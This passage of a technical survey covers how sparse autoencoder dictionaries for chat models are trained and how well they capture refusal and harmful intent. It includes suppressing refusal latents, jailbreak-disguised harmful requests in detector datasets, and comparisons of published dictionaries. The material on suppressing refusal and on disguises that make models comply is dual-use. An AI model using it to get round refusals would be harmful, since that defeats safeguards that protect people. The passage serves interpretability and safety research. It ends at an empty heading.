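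The harm latents acted earlier than the refusal latents. Suppressing the harm latents reduced the activation of the refusal latents by about half in both models, whereas suppressing much larger random sets of latents reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) examines this earlier stage more closely in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, also using Gemma Scope. Lee, Breck and Arditi calculated which changes at layer 5 would most increase activation along the refusal direction at layer 15, then looked for latents whose decoder columns pointed in the same direction as those changes.

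In tests on three harmless requests that the model normally answers, strengthening one latent was enough to make it refuse. A latent for infectious disease made it refuse to explain a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and a latent for scams made it refuse to explain how to get a client to pay for a service. In the second case, the model replied that it would not help scam people.

These latents represent subjects rather than refusal. Adding one apparently makes the request look harmful, and the later layers then produce the refusal. An SAE can therefore contain a latent that triggers refusal without having one that represents the decision to refuse. The evidence is preliminary because the team wrote the three prompts to be near the model's threshold for refusal and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

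### Harm, caution and refusal

The studies set their dictionaries different tasks, which explains most of the apparent disagreement about how well web-text dictionaries capture refusal:

| Study | Dictionary | Task | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Base model, pretraining documents | Trigger refusal of a borderline request | One, for a harmful subject |
| *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* | Base models, with pretraining documents for Gemma | Suppress refusal | 20 across several layers |
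| Galichin and colleagues | Base model, SlimPajama | Approximate the refusal direction at one layer | 64 for a cosine of 0.51 |
| Kissane and colleagues | Chat model, the Pile | Match one latent from a chat dictionary | More than 32 |

None of these web-text dictionaries had a single latent that represented refusal in general, so the poor result on Qwen is compatible with the successful interventions on Gemma and Llama.

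Still, it would be wrong to say that web-text dictionaries represent only harmful subjects. The best evidence comes from harmful requests disguised to look innocent. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* compared such requests with openly harmful versions that the models refused. These are the average falls in latent activation caused by the disguise:

| Model | Latents | Disguise worked | Disguise failed |
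|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

The refusal latents fell much more when the model complied than when it still refused. The harm latents did too, but the difference was smaller. A few latents for caution and restriction, learned from a base model, therefore carried some information about the model's decision as well as the subject of the request.

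The shared refusal latents also helped predict that decision. The researchers trained a classifier on openly harmful and harmless requests, using only these latents. They then tested whether it would classify disguised requests as harmless when the model had answered them. It did so for 85% of them on Gemma and 66% on Llama. A classifier using a layer's whole activation did so for 52% and 3%, because it mostly still identified the requests as harmful.

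Most methods for finding refusal latents don't separate refusal from harmfulness. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, for example, scores latents by how much more often they activate on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a latent for either can score well.

It is less clear whether chat data would gather this scattered information into fewer latents on larger models. Minder's crosscoder found latents for several triggers of refusal, but Minder's team did not train another crosscoder on web text alone. Galichin's team trained SAEs on six chat models with LMSYS-Chat-1M, but reports the refusal test only for a base-model SAE. Running the same test on the SAE for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B would show whether it needs fewer than 64 latents, though both the model and the training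 text would differ from the original test.

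## Training experiments on how to supply the chat data

Developers who want a dictionary to cover conversations can fine-tune one trained on web text, which takes far fewer tokens than training a new one. They have to choose a starting dictionary and decide whether to free some latents for new concepts and whether the model should read conversations one at a time or joined together. Experiments so far suggest that fine-tuning the dictionary works about as well as retraining it, and that most variations on fine-tuning make little measurable difference.

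### Adapting a dictionary with five million tokens

In July 2024, Kissane's team found that base-model SAEs mostly transfer to chat models, and they also tried to fix the part that did not transfer. About 0.2% of the activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B were far larger than the rest, nearly all of them at line breaks or at the token that marks the start of a text. Including these activations raised the base-model SAE's mean squared error on the Pile from 1,327 to 724,350.

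The team continued training this SAE on 5 million tokens of activations from the chat model. The SAE they had trained from scratch on the chat model had used 800 million. With the unusual activations included, the results on the Pile were:

| SAE | Tokens from the chat model | L0 | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model SAE, unchanged | None | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base-model SAE, fine-tuned | 5 million | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
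| Chat-model SAE, from scratch | 800 million | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The team kept the original learning rate, raising it to its full value over the first 5% of fine-tuning and lowering it to zero over the last 20%. They applied the original sparsity penalty at full strength from the start and cut the batch size from 4,096 activations to 256. With smaller batches, fine-tuning on 5 million tokens gave about 19,500 updates, a tenth of the roughly 195,000 in the full run, which used 160 times as many tokens. These settings were the team's first attempt on Mistral, and they suspected that better ones existed.

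Fine-tuning closed 89% of the gap in explained variance, but the unusual activations had caused most of that gap. Without them, the unchanged SAE explained 60.9% of the variance and the chat-model SAE explained 69.2%. Including them hardly changes the chat-model SAE's score, so it probably hardly changes the fine-tuned SAE's either. If so, fine-tuning closed about half of the gap on ordinary tokens. It also reduced the number of active latents from 126 to 86.

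The result for Qwen1.5 0.5B was stronger. Before fine-tuning, the base-model SAE explained 59.2% of the variance, even with the unusual activations excluded. After fine-tuning on 2.5 million activations from the chat model, it explained 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the SAE trained from scratch, and both had an L0 of 28.

The 5 million tokens used for fine-tuning were ordinary Pile text processed by the chat model, not conversations, and the test text also came from the Pile. The experiment shows that an SAE can adjust to a model's new weights with little extra training. Learning concepts that occur mainly in conversations could be harder, because the SAE may have no suitable latent to adjust. As a next step, the team suggested fine-tuning on conversations with the chat model's own replies. They did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those of an SAE trained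 from scratch.

### Adding conversations to Gemma Scope

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several ways of using conversations to train SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The existing Gemma Scope SAEs for that model had done poorly at detecting harmful requests, and the team suspected this was because the SAEs' training text lacked rollouts.

Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data alone and also fine-tuned existing Gemma Scope SAEs on it. They varied the fine-tuning in four ways:

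| Choice | Options | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SAE | One for the base model, or one for the chat model | The chat-model SAE already fits the chat model's weights and control tokens |
| Length of training | Start from a finished SAE, or from an earlier point so that the total number of steps matched | Extra training could improve an SAE whatever the text |
| Existing latents | Keep them all, or re-initialise some at random | Web concepts may already occupy every latent |
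| Test-related prompts | Leave them out, or add repeated copies of the prompts used to train the harm detectors | More examples could help the SAE learn the concept |

Matching the number of steps let the team check that chat data helped even when the total amount of training stayed the same. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, by contrast, the SAEs that improved after fine-tuning on conversations had also trained for longer, so the extra training could explain part of the gain.

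Re-initialising a latent replaces its learned weights with random ones, so it can learn a new concept during brief fine-tuning.

### A test on harmful intent

The test was to detect whether a user intended harm. A harmful request was still labeled harmful when disguising it got the model to comply, so the test measured harmfulness rather than refusal.

The experiment used 4,046 prompts to train the detectors, 1,014 to validate them and 3,850 to test them on unfamiliar data. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text meant to get past the model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocuous, such as the number of words in it. The test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocuous tasks, so a detector that had only memorised the training formats would do badly on them.

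Smith and colleagues compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that scores each activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates:

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A probe at layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A very simple method could therefore extract nearly all the information needed for the task from the activations.

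The team also trained classifiers on the SAEs' latents, using one latent or a set of 2 to 50. As input, they took each latent's highest activation in the prompt or its activation at one fixed position. Activations at the control token that closes the user's turn worked about as well as the highest activations from the whole prompt, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about harmful content at that token.

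No single latent in the original SAEs could fit even the training prompts. Single latents did much better after the SAEs were fine-tuned on chat data, and the best one came close to the linear probe in some cases. Overall, chat data closed about half of the gap between the SAE classifiers and the linear probe. Classifiers that used five or more latents closed most of the remaining gap, but they still did worse on the unfamiliar prompts than on the familiar ones.

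The linear probe, which had access to the whole activation, generalised better than a few interpretable latents. The drop on unfamiliar prompts surprised the team, who had expected the latents to generalise better because a small set leaves less room for accidental patterns.

### Information missing from the reconstruction

A dictionary can fail this test in two ways. It may lose information about harmful intent, or it may keep the information but spread it over too many latents for a small classifier to use. To measure the loss, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions. The score of such a probe is a weighted sum of every latent's activation, plus a constant:

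$$w\cdot\hat{x}+b=\sum_j f_j(x)\,(w\cdot d_j)+w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+b$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder column of latent $j$. The probe therefore does not require the concept to fit in a few latents. These are the drops in performance compared with a probe on the real activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
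| Fine-tuned on chat data, matched steps | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Chat data reduced the drop by about a fifth on unfamiliar prompts. The fine-tuned SAE did slightly worse on familiar prompts, although both drops there were tiny.

The improvement was larger for classifiers that used only a few latents. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that chat data helped mainly by gathering into a few latents information that the original dictionary had already captured but spread across many. This fits the Qwen refusal comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, where one chat latent could replace dozens of web-text latents.

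More chat data might not close the remaining gap. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent that matches how people labelled the prompts. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to capture the labellers' definition, whereas a linear probe can learn it directly. Smith and colleagues also consider that the dictionary may lack some relevant directions, or that it may represent accidental differences between the datasets as well as it represents harm. Of these problems, better training text could most plausibly help with the missing directions.

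The comparison also favours the linear probe because the probe is trained with labels, unlike the SAE. Probes often do well against SAEs on other tasks too, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE classifiers do not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions. The shortfall on Gemma is therefore weak evidence that its SAEs needed to be fine-tuned on different conversations.

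The SAEs did help improve the test itself. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such formatting differences before training the final classifiers, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But an SAE may not be essential for finding such problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well with simpler methods as with SAEs.

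### Why the recipes looked alike

As long as training included rollouts in some form, SAEs trained from scratch on chat data and SAEs fine-tuned on it detected harmful intent about equally well. The starting SAE, the number of steps, re-initialisation and the added prompts made no systematic difference either. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on some chat data. Google DeepMind later adopted this approach for Gemma Scope 2.

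This is a sensible default because it is the easiest option, but the test may have been too noisy to show which option is best. Smith and colleagues suspect that a larger set of prompts might have revealed differences. By a rough calculation, more prompts would probably solve only part of the problem. If half of the 3,850 unfamiliar prompts were harmful and all were independent, an AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.004, which is small enough for the test to detect many useful improvements.

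The prompts were not independent, since many shared the same disguise or innocuous task. Retraining an SAE with a new random seed also changes its latents, and adding test prompts does not reduce this variation. It would be better to train several SAEs with each recipe and test them on a wider range of disguises.

Adding the detector's training prompts had no clear effect. This is surprising given the frequency argument, because the prompts should have made harmful intent much more common in the SAE's data. The ordinary chat data may already have contained enough harmful requests, or harmful intent may combine several concepts, so that extra examples would not give it a single latent. The experiment would be more informative with a behaviour that is rare in ordinary conversations and that a single direction is known to control.

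It is also unclear why re-initialisation gave no benefit. Existing latents may change enough during fine-tuning that resetting them is unnecessary. The new latents may also have had too little training to become useful.

### Interpretability scores and re-initialised latents

The interpretability scores did show a possible drawback of re-initialisation. To score a latent, a language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes an explanation. The model then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the latent will activate on other passages. The score, $s_j$, is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

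Smith and colleagues weighted each score by $p_j$, the share of tokens on which the latent activates:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{\sum_j p_j s_j}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The weighting can change the result a lot. Suppose 99 latents score 0.9 and each activates on 1 token in 10,000, while one latent scores 0.1 and activates on 1 token in 10. The ordinary average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.17, because most of the activations a researcher would see come from the uninterpretable latent.

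Without re-initialisation, fine-tuning the base-model SAEs gave slightly higher scores than fine-tuning the chat-model SAEs, so developers can start from an ordinary base-model SAE without first training a separate one on template-wrapped documents. With re-initialisation, fine-tuning could leave an SAE less interpretable than the original chat-model SAEs, though it still improved the detection of harmful intent.

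Smith and colleagues suggest that this happened because fine-tuning was short, so the new latents had much less training than the ones they replaced. The replaced latents may also have been interpretable without being relevant to harm. A dictionary can therefore become more useful for one task while becoming harder to interpret overall.

These scores depend on the test text as well as the SAE. Chat text gives more weight than web text would to latents that activate often in conversations, so the small advantage of starting from a base-model SAE could change with different test text. The case against re-initialisation is a little stronger, because re-initialisation had a possible drawback and no clear benefit.

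### Packed blocks and separate conversations

Packing, the usual practice of joining texts together and cutting them into equal blocks, puts unrelated text before most conversations and can cut off their beginnings or ends. Li and colleagues propose processing each conversation on its own instead. They call this Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), and also describe it in a forum post, *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*. Their experiments compare three ways of training an SAE for a chat model:

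| Method | Text | How the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Packed web text | The Pile | In blocks of 2,048 tokens |
| Packed conversations | Five public instruction and chat datasets | In blocks of 2,048 tokens |
| FAST | The same instruction and chat datasets | One conversation at a time, up to 8,192 tokens |

The instruction and chat data contained about 4.8 million conversations after near-duplicates were removed. It included LMSYS-Chat-1M and conversations with ChatGPT, so the text given to the models under study again consisted mostly of other models' replies. Li and colleagues trained SAEs for seven chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 8 billion parameters, and used 40.96 million tokens for each SAE. They then measured reconstruction error on 5,000 other conversations.

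The difference between packed web text and packed conversations is mainly due to the text, while the difference between packed conversations and FAST is mainly due to packing. The second difference may also reflect the chat template, which Li and colleagues describe as a step in FAST, whereas they describe the packed conversations only as joined data from the same collection. If the packed conversations lacked the template, some of the apparent effect of packing came from the template's control tokens.

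### How much came from the text

The headline result of Li and colleagues concerns control tokens at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, with the standard SAE design. They report mean squared error as a base-2 logarithm, so a drop of 1 halves the error. The values were 5.1985 for packed web text, 1.5093 for packed conversations and 0.6468 for FAST. The improvements were therefore

$$2^{5.1985-1.5093}\approx 12.9,\qquad 2^{1.5093-0.6468}\approx 1.8$$

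Switching to conversations cut the error by a factor of 13, while separating the conversations cut it by less than half again.

The full results cover 40 combinations of model, layer and dictionary width for the standard design. Taking the median change over all 40 gives:

| Error measured on | Effect of using conversations | Further effect of separating them |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 24% lower | 2% lower |
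| Control tokens | 52% lower | 50% lower |

For the average token, the choice of text mattered much more than separating the conversations. Training on conversations reduced the error in all 40 combinations, while separating them increased it in nine, including five of the six for Qwen2.5-3B. The two changes mattered about equally for control tokens, which make up a small share of a conversation but are important for studying refusal.

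The effect of packing also varied between models. In 17 of 18 combinations for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, separating the conversations reduced the error on control tokens more than changing the text did. For the Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, changing the text usually reduced it more.

The position of the control tokens could explain this pattern. The first token in a sequence often has an unusually large activation, like those Kissane's team had to repair on Mistral. Qwen's template begins with the control token that opens a turn, so that token comes first when each conversation is a separate sequence. When conversations are packed into blocks, most start mid-block, and only one token in every 2,048 comes first. An SAE trained on packed text would therefore have few examples of these large activations, yet they could account for much of the error when the test conversations are separate.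 Llama's template starts with a different token, which Li and colleagues do not count as a control token.

One sign of such activations is a latent in the FAST dictionary for Qwen2.5-1.5B whose peak activation on the turn-opening token averaged 426, while no other latent averaged more than 2 on that token. If position is the explanation, processing conversations separately is still useful, because people use chat models one conversation at a time. But the benefit would come from including realistic first tokens, and a developer might get much of it by starting every packed block with a new conversation. Measuring the error without the first few tokens of each conversation would help test this explanation.

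### Unrelated context and noisy gradients

Li and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that unrelated text earlier in a packed block adds noise to the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the SAE's weights. They write the gradient from a packed conversation as the gradient from the conversation on its own plus an error:

$$g_{\text{packed}}=g_{\text{separate}}+\varepsilon$$

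If the error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the useful part, packing leaves the average gradient unchanged but increases its variance. The ratio of signal to noise then falls:

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{separate}}}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{separate}}+\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}$$

On Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio at the start of training was 0.50 for FAST and 0.24 for packed conversations. If the average gradient was the same for both, packing roughly doubled the variance. A standard bound for a simpler training algorithm would then allow about twice as many steps to reach the same point. Li and colleagues trained their SAEs with Adam instead and treat the bound only as a guide.

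One experiment tested the explanation by placing 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation and keeping the rest of FAST the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.28 at the first step and from 0.37 to 0.20 at step 100. It also fell on Qwen2.5-7B, but only slightly at some steps.

These measurements are good evidence that unrelated context makes early gradients noisier, but they cover only the first 100 of about 320,000 training steps, so they don't show how much worse the finished SAE becomes. The ratio also predicts the final error poorly. On Llama-3.1-8B, packed web text and packed conversations had similar ratios at the start (0.26 and 0.24), yet the SAEs trained on conversations had about half the error or less on control tokens at four of the five layers.

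Li and colleagues ruled out longer context as the explanation for FAST's lower error. FAST allowed conversations of up to 8,192 tokens, four times the length of a packed block. When they limited it to 2,048 tokens on one Llama SAE, it did almost as well as before and still had a lower error than training on packed conversations. About 97% of the conversations already fit within that limit.

### Interpretability and missing sparsity controls

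Packing seems to matter more for interpretability than for average reconstruction error. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent from 1 to 5 for how consistent a pattern it found in the five contexts that most strongly activated it. For Llama-3.2-3B, 7.0% of the latents scored 4 or 5 with packed web text, 10.2% with packed conversations and 21.1% with FAST. Switching from web text to conversations therefore added about 3 percentage points, and keeping the conversations separate added about 11 more.

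The rating is based on a latent's five strongest contexts, so a latent can look consistent there and still respond to unrelated things at lower activations. Even with FAST, nearly four-fifths of the latents scored below 4. The SAEs were also trained on only about a tenth as many tokens as those in the Qwen refusal comparison. With more training, the advantage of FAST might shrink if packing mainly slows learning, or persist if packing leads the SAE to learn different latents.

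A more serious weakness of the reconstruction results is that Li and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all three methods but did not match L0. Changing the text can change how many latents are active under the same penalty, so part of an apparent improvement may come from a less sparse code.

This problem is probably worst for their JumpReLU SAEs. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the narrower FAST dictionary had an error about half a million times smaller with the JumpReLU design than with the standard one. Such a small error suggests that the JumpReLU SAE was using a very large number of latents. Separating the conversations instead of packing them also had erratic effects. It reduced the error more than a thousandfold in the Qwen case but increased it by a factor of 23 at layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B. The medians above therefore include only the standard SAEs.

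Li and colleagues also did not test whether FAST represents refusal or harmful intent in fewer latents. It would be equally useful to fine-tune two copies of an SAE trained on web text, one on packed conversations and the other on separate ones, with the same L0. That would show whether packing still matters when the SAE has already learned most of its latents from web text.

Developers can separate their conversations without waiting for that result. In the timing tests, FAST took 15–21% less time than training on packed web text, so the change appears to save compute even if it turns out to improve the finished dictionary only slightly.

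## What the published dictionaries were trained on

Most researchers who study a chat model use a dictionary that someone else trained, so they don't choose the text it was trained on. Release papers and model cards describe that text, although many omit the number of tokens or the share that came from conversations.

The largest releases of 2024 were trained only on pretraining-style text. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on text that resembled its pretraining data and contained no conversations between a human and an assistant. Lieberum and colleagues used pretraining documents for all of Gemma Scope, including the SAEs for a chat model. Llama Scope used SlimPajama for training and a chat dataset, WildChat, only to test the finished SAEs.

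Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, used conversations instead. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) introduces two more. Its *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* contains two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One was trained on Goodfire's own reasoning dataset and the other on OpenR1-Math, a public set of math problems with solutions written by R1.

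Several releases combine web text with other data. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* uses SlimPajama and OpenR1-Math. SKwra's *Safety Dictionary Top-K* describes SAEs trained on SlimPajama and safety-related questions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs on web text first and then on conversations. Some SAEs for chat models are still trained on web text alone, such as *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, a small upload from July 2026.

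| Release | Date | Model | Text | Chat share | Chat template | Source of replies | Tokens per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dictionaries | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Similar to pretraining data | 0% | No | None | Not stated |
| Gemma Scope, base models | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Pretraining documents | 0% | No | None | 4–16 billion |
| Gemma Scope, chat model | August 2024 | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Pretraining documents | 0% | Yes | None | 4 or 8 billion |
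| Goodfire, first SAE | September 2024 | Llama 3 8B, chat version | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 100% | Implied | Various models | Not stated |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | SlimPajama | 0% | No | None | Not stated |
| Goodfire, open SAEs | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, chat versions | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 100% | Not stated | Various models | Not stated |
| Llama Scope R1 | February 2025 | A Llama 8B model trained on R1's outputs | SlimPajama, OpenR1-Math | 0%, 50% or 100% mathematics | Not stated | DeepSeek R1 | 800 million |
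| Goodfire, R1 SAEs | 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning data or OpenR1-Math | No ordinary chat stated | Not stated | DeepSeek R1 for OpenR1-Math | Not stated |
| Gemma Scope 2, chat models | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Pretraining text, then conversations | No single figure | Not stated | The model under study | Not stated |
| Safety Dictionary Top-K | Undated | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B | SlimPajama, BeaverTails | 50% | Yes, for BeaverTails | The model under study | 500 million |
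| Qwen3-8B upload | July 2026 | Qwen3-8B | FineFineWeb | 0% | Not stated | None | About 100 million |

### Web text at scale

Lieberum and colleagues give the fullest account of how much text they used. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents trained on 16 billion, and all other widths trained on 8 billion. The widest SAEs therefore had 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but only four times as much text. In tokens per latent, that is

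$$\frac{4\times10^9}{16\,384}\approx 244\,000\qquad\text{against}\qquad\frac{16\times10^9}{1\,048\,576}\approx 15\,300$$

If data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Templeton and colleagues reason, the widest SAEs needed 256 billion tokens to match the narrowest. They could lack a rare concept because their training data contained too few examples of it, even if they had enough latents. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* proposed using these SAEs to test whether a wider web-text dictionary captures refusal. If they failed, a wide dictionary trained on more text might still capture it. But the test would be much stronger than the original, because a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 1,600 times in 16 billion tokens, compared with 40 times in the Qwen experiment.

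The SAEs were for the second generation of Gemma, but the documents resembled the first generation's pretraining text. When Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on different parts of the Pile, they did best on formulaic mathematics and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the SAEs did badly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. That would be another case of an SAE doing badly on text that was rare in its training data, but some kinds of text may also be harder to reconstruct regardless of training data.

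Llama Scope's paper gives no total token count. The *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists the dataset as SlimPajama-627B and the passage length as 1,024 tokens. The "627B" in the name is the size of the whole collection in tokens, so it does not show how much of it the SAEs processed.

Developers have also trained dictionaries for reasoning models on web text. EleutherAI lists a collection of educational web pages as the dataset for its *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a sublayer's output from its input. This one is for a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, so its usefulness for studying reasoning depends on how well it transfers from web pages to reasoning text.

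### Goodfire's case for conversations

McGrath's claim that chat data works best comes from Goodfire's work on layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team wanted latents that users could steer, meaning strengthen or weaken to change how an assistant behaves. Chat data worked better than web text from FineWeb. Goodfire suggests this is because many latents that affect behaviour, such as those that set the style of a reply, activate on the chat template's control tokens, which ordinary web text lacks.

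Many of the chat-only latents in Minder's crosscoder activated mainly on template tokens, which supports part of that explanation. But Kissane's web-text dictionary was also trained on those tokens and still captured refusal poorly.

Goodfire also tried mixing web text with several chat and instruction datasets, because suitable chat data was scarce. The mixtures produced a wider variety of latents, many of them interpretable, but also far more that were dead or very rarely active. The latents from the mixtures seemed to the team much less suitable for steering than those from LMSYS-Chat-1M alone.

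Goodfire's explanation is that a latent becomes interpretable before it becomes good for steering. More varied text contains more concepts, so with a fixed number of tokens each concept gets fewer examples, and its latent may not become good for steering. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 in 100,000 chat tokens and nowhere else. In a run of 400 million tokens, it appears 4,000 times if all the text is chat but only 2,000 times if half of it is. Doubling the length of the run would restore the missing examples, so Goodfire expects mixtures to do better as training runs grow.

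The claim deserves some weight because Goodfire tried the alternatives on a fairly large model and had a practical reason to pick the best one. However, Goodfire gives no ratios, token counts or scores for the alternatives. The number of dead latents also depends on the text used to count them. If the team used conversations to count them, latents for web topics would look dead even if they worked well on documents.

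Goodfire's judgement also concerned steering a chat model. For the two SAEs it released in 2025, Goodfire had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate steered replies from 0 to 10 on behaviours such as talking like a pirate. The release includes no comparison with an SAE trained on web text. Goodfire again used LMSYS-Chat-1M to train the larger of the two, the SAE for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents in its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% of those in its Llama 3.3 70B SAE because they were harmful or dead. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, and Goodfire traces them to parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations. The percentages include dead latents, so we cannot tell from them how common the harmful ones were. Researchers who study refusal need latents for harmful requests, and Goodfire may have removed some of them.

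### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's second release covers chat models much more fully than its first. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version. McDougall and colleagues trained these counterparts on users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, with replies generated by the corresponding Gemma 3 chat model. Goodfire's Llama SAEs, by contrast, were trained mostly on text written by other models.

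McDougall and colleagues chose dictionary fine-tuning because earlier results suggested that it preserves reconstruction and interpretability without replacing many latents. They add that it speeds up training and makes each chat-model SAE directly comparable with the one it started from. They cite the July 2024 transfer experiments in support, although the later experiments by Smith and colleagues are more relevant because they used conversations.

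The paper does not give a token count for either stage. It describes in detail only what changed from the first Gemma Scope, which suggests that the first stage again used somewhere between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The training settings imply a lower minimum. The sparsity penalty took 50,000 steps to reach full strength, with 4,096 activations per step, and

$$50\,000\times4\,096\approx 205\ \text{million}$$

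There is no similar clue to how many tokens the second stage used. It could have been a few million, as in Kissane's adaptation of the Mistral SAE, or several billion.

The published tests also provide little evidence about conversations. McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction on 2,048 passages of pretraining text, and their interpretability scores by activation frequency are for SAEs on a base model. Their one result for a chat model compares kinds of transcoder, not SAEs, on a single non-conversational prompt, "The National Data Authority (N". The release therefore does not show how much the second stage improved reconstruction of the chat models' replies, or whether it produced clearer latents for refusal.

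The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs on the 4B chat model is less informative than the paper and does not mention the training text. It also describes one folder as containing SAEs for the 270M base model, apparently a leftover from another card, so it is safer to check an SAE's configuration file as well to see which model it belongs to.

Even so, a researcher could take the refusal direction from a Gemma 3 chat model and compare how accurately the original SAE and its fine-tuned counterpart reconstruct it, and how many latents each needs. The comparison would measure the effect of the whole second stage of training, not of the text alone.

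### Mixtures with a stated ratio

Llama Scope R1, which Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates to February 2025, is the closest of these releases to a sweep over ratios. OpenMOSS sorted the SAEs into three folders, whose names appear to give the number of tokens from each source:

| SlimPajama | OpenR1-Math | Share of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 0 | 0% |
| 400 million | 400 million | 50% |
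| 0 | 800 million | 100% |

Neuronpedia's page for one SAE in the middle group lists both datasets, which supports this reading. OpenMOSS's 31-byte README doesn't compare the three.

All three groups of SAEs trained on the same total number of tokens, so running them on the same text would show how the mix of training data affects reconstruction. But the middle group trained on half as much web text as the first. If it did worse on web pages, the cause could be either the smaller amount of web text or the use of some latents for mathematics. Comparing it with an SAE trained on 400 million tokens of SlimPajama alone would distinguish these two causes.

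Such a test would also be more informative about reasoning than about refusal. Solutions to mathematics problems are assistant replies, but they rarely respond to requests an assistant would decline. A dictionary could improve greatly on them without learning anything about refused requests.

SKwra reports that half of its training text is SlimPajama and half is BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers for research on AI safety. SKwra kept the BeaverTails prompts but replaced the answers with replies from the target model, using that model's chat template. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, 64 of them active per token, and was trained on 500 million tokens. Half of the activations in each batch came from the base model and half from the chat model, so that one dictionary could work for both.

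That second split makes the 50% harder to interpret. If it is independent of the first, the chat model processing conversations supplied only

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=25\%$$

of the activations. A mixture can also be half chat by number of documents instead of by tokens. If a web page averages 1,000 tokens and a conversation averages 250, equal numbers of each give a chat share of

$$\frac{250}{1000+250}=20\%$$

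The kind of conversation matters as much as the amount. BeaverTails concentrates on safety, so 250 million tokens based on its prompts probably contain far more dangerous requests than the same amount of LMSYS-Chat-1M. That should help the dictionary learn latents for such requests, but it leaves far fewer training examples of an assistant's other work, such as writing summaries or keeping to a requested length.

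### Why two-stage training has no single ratio

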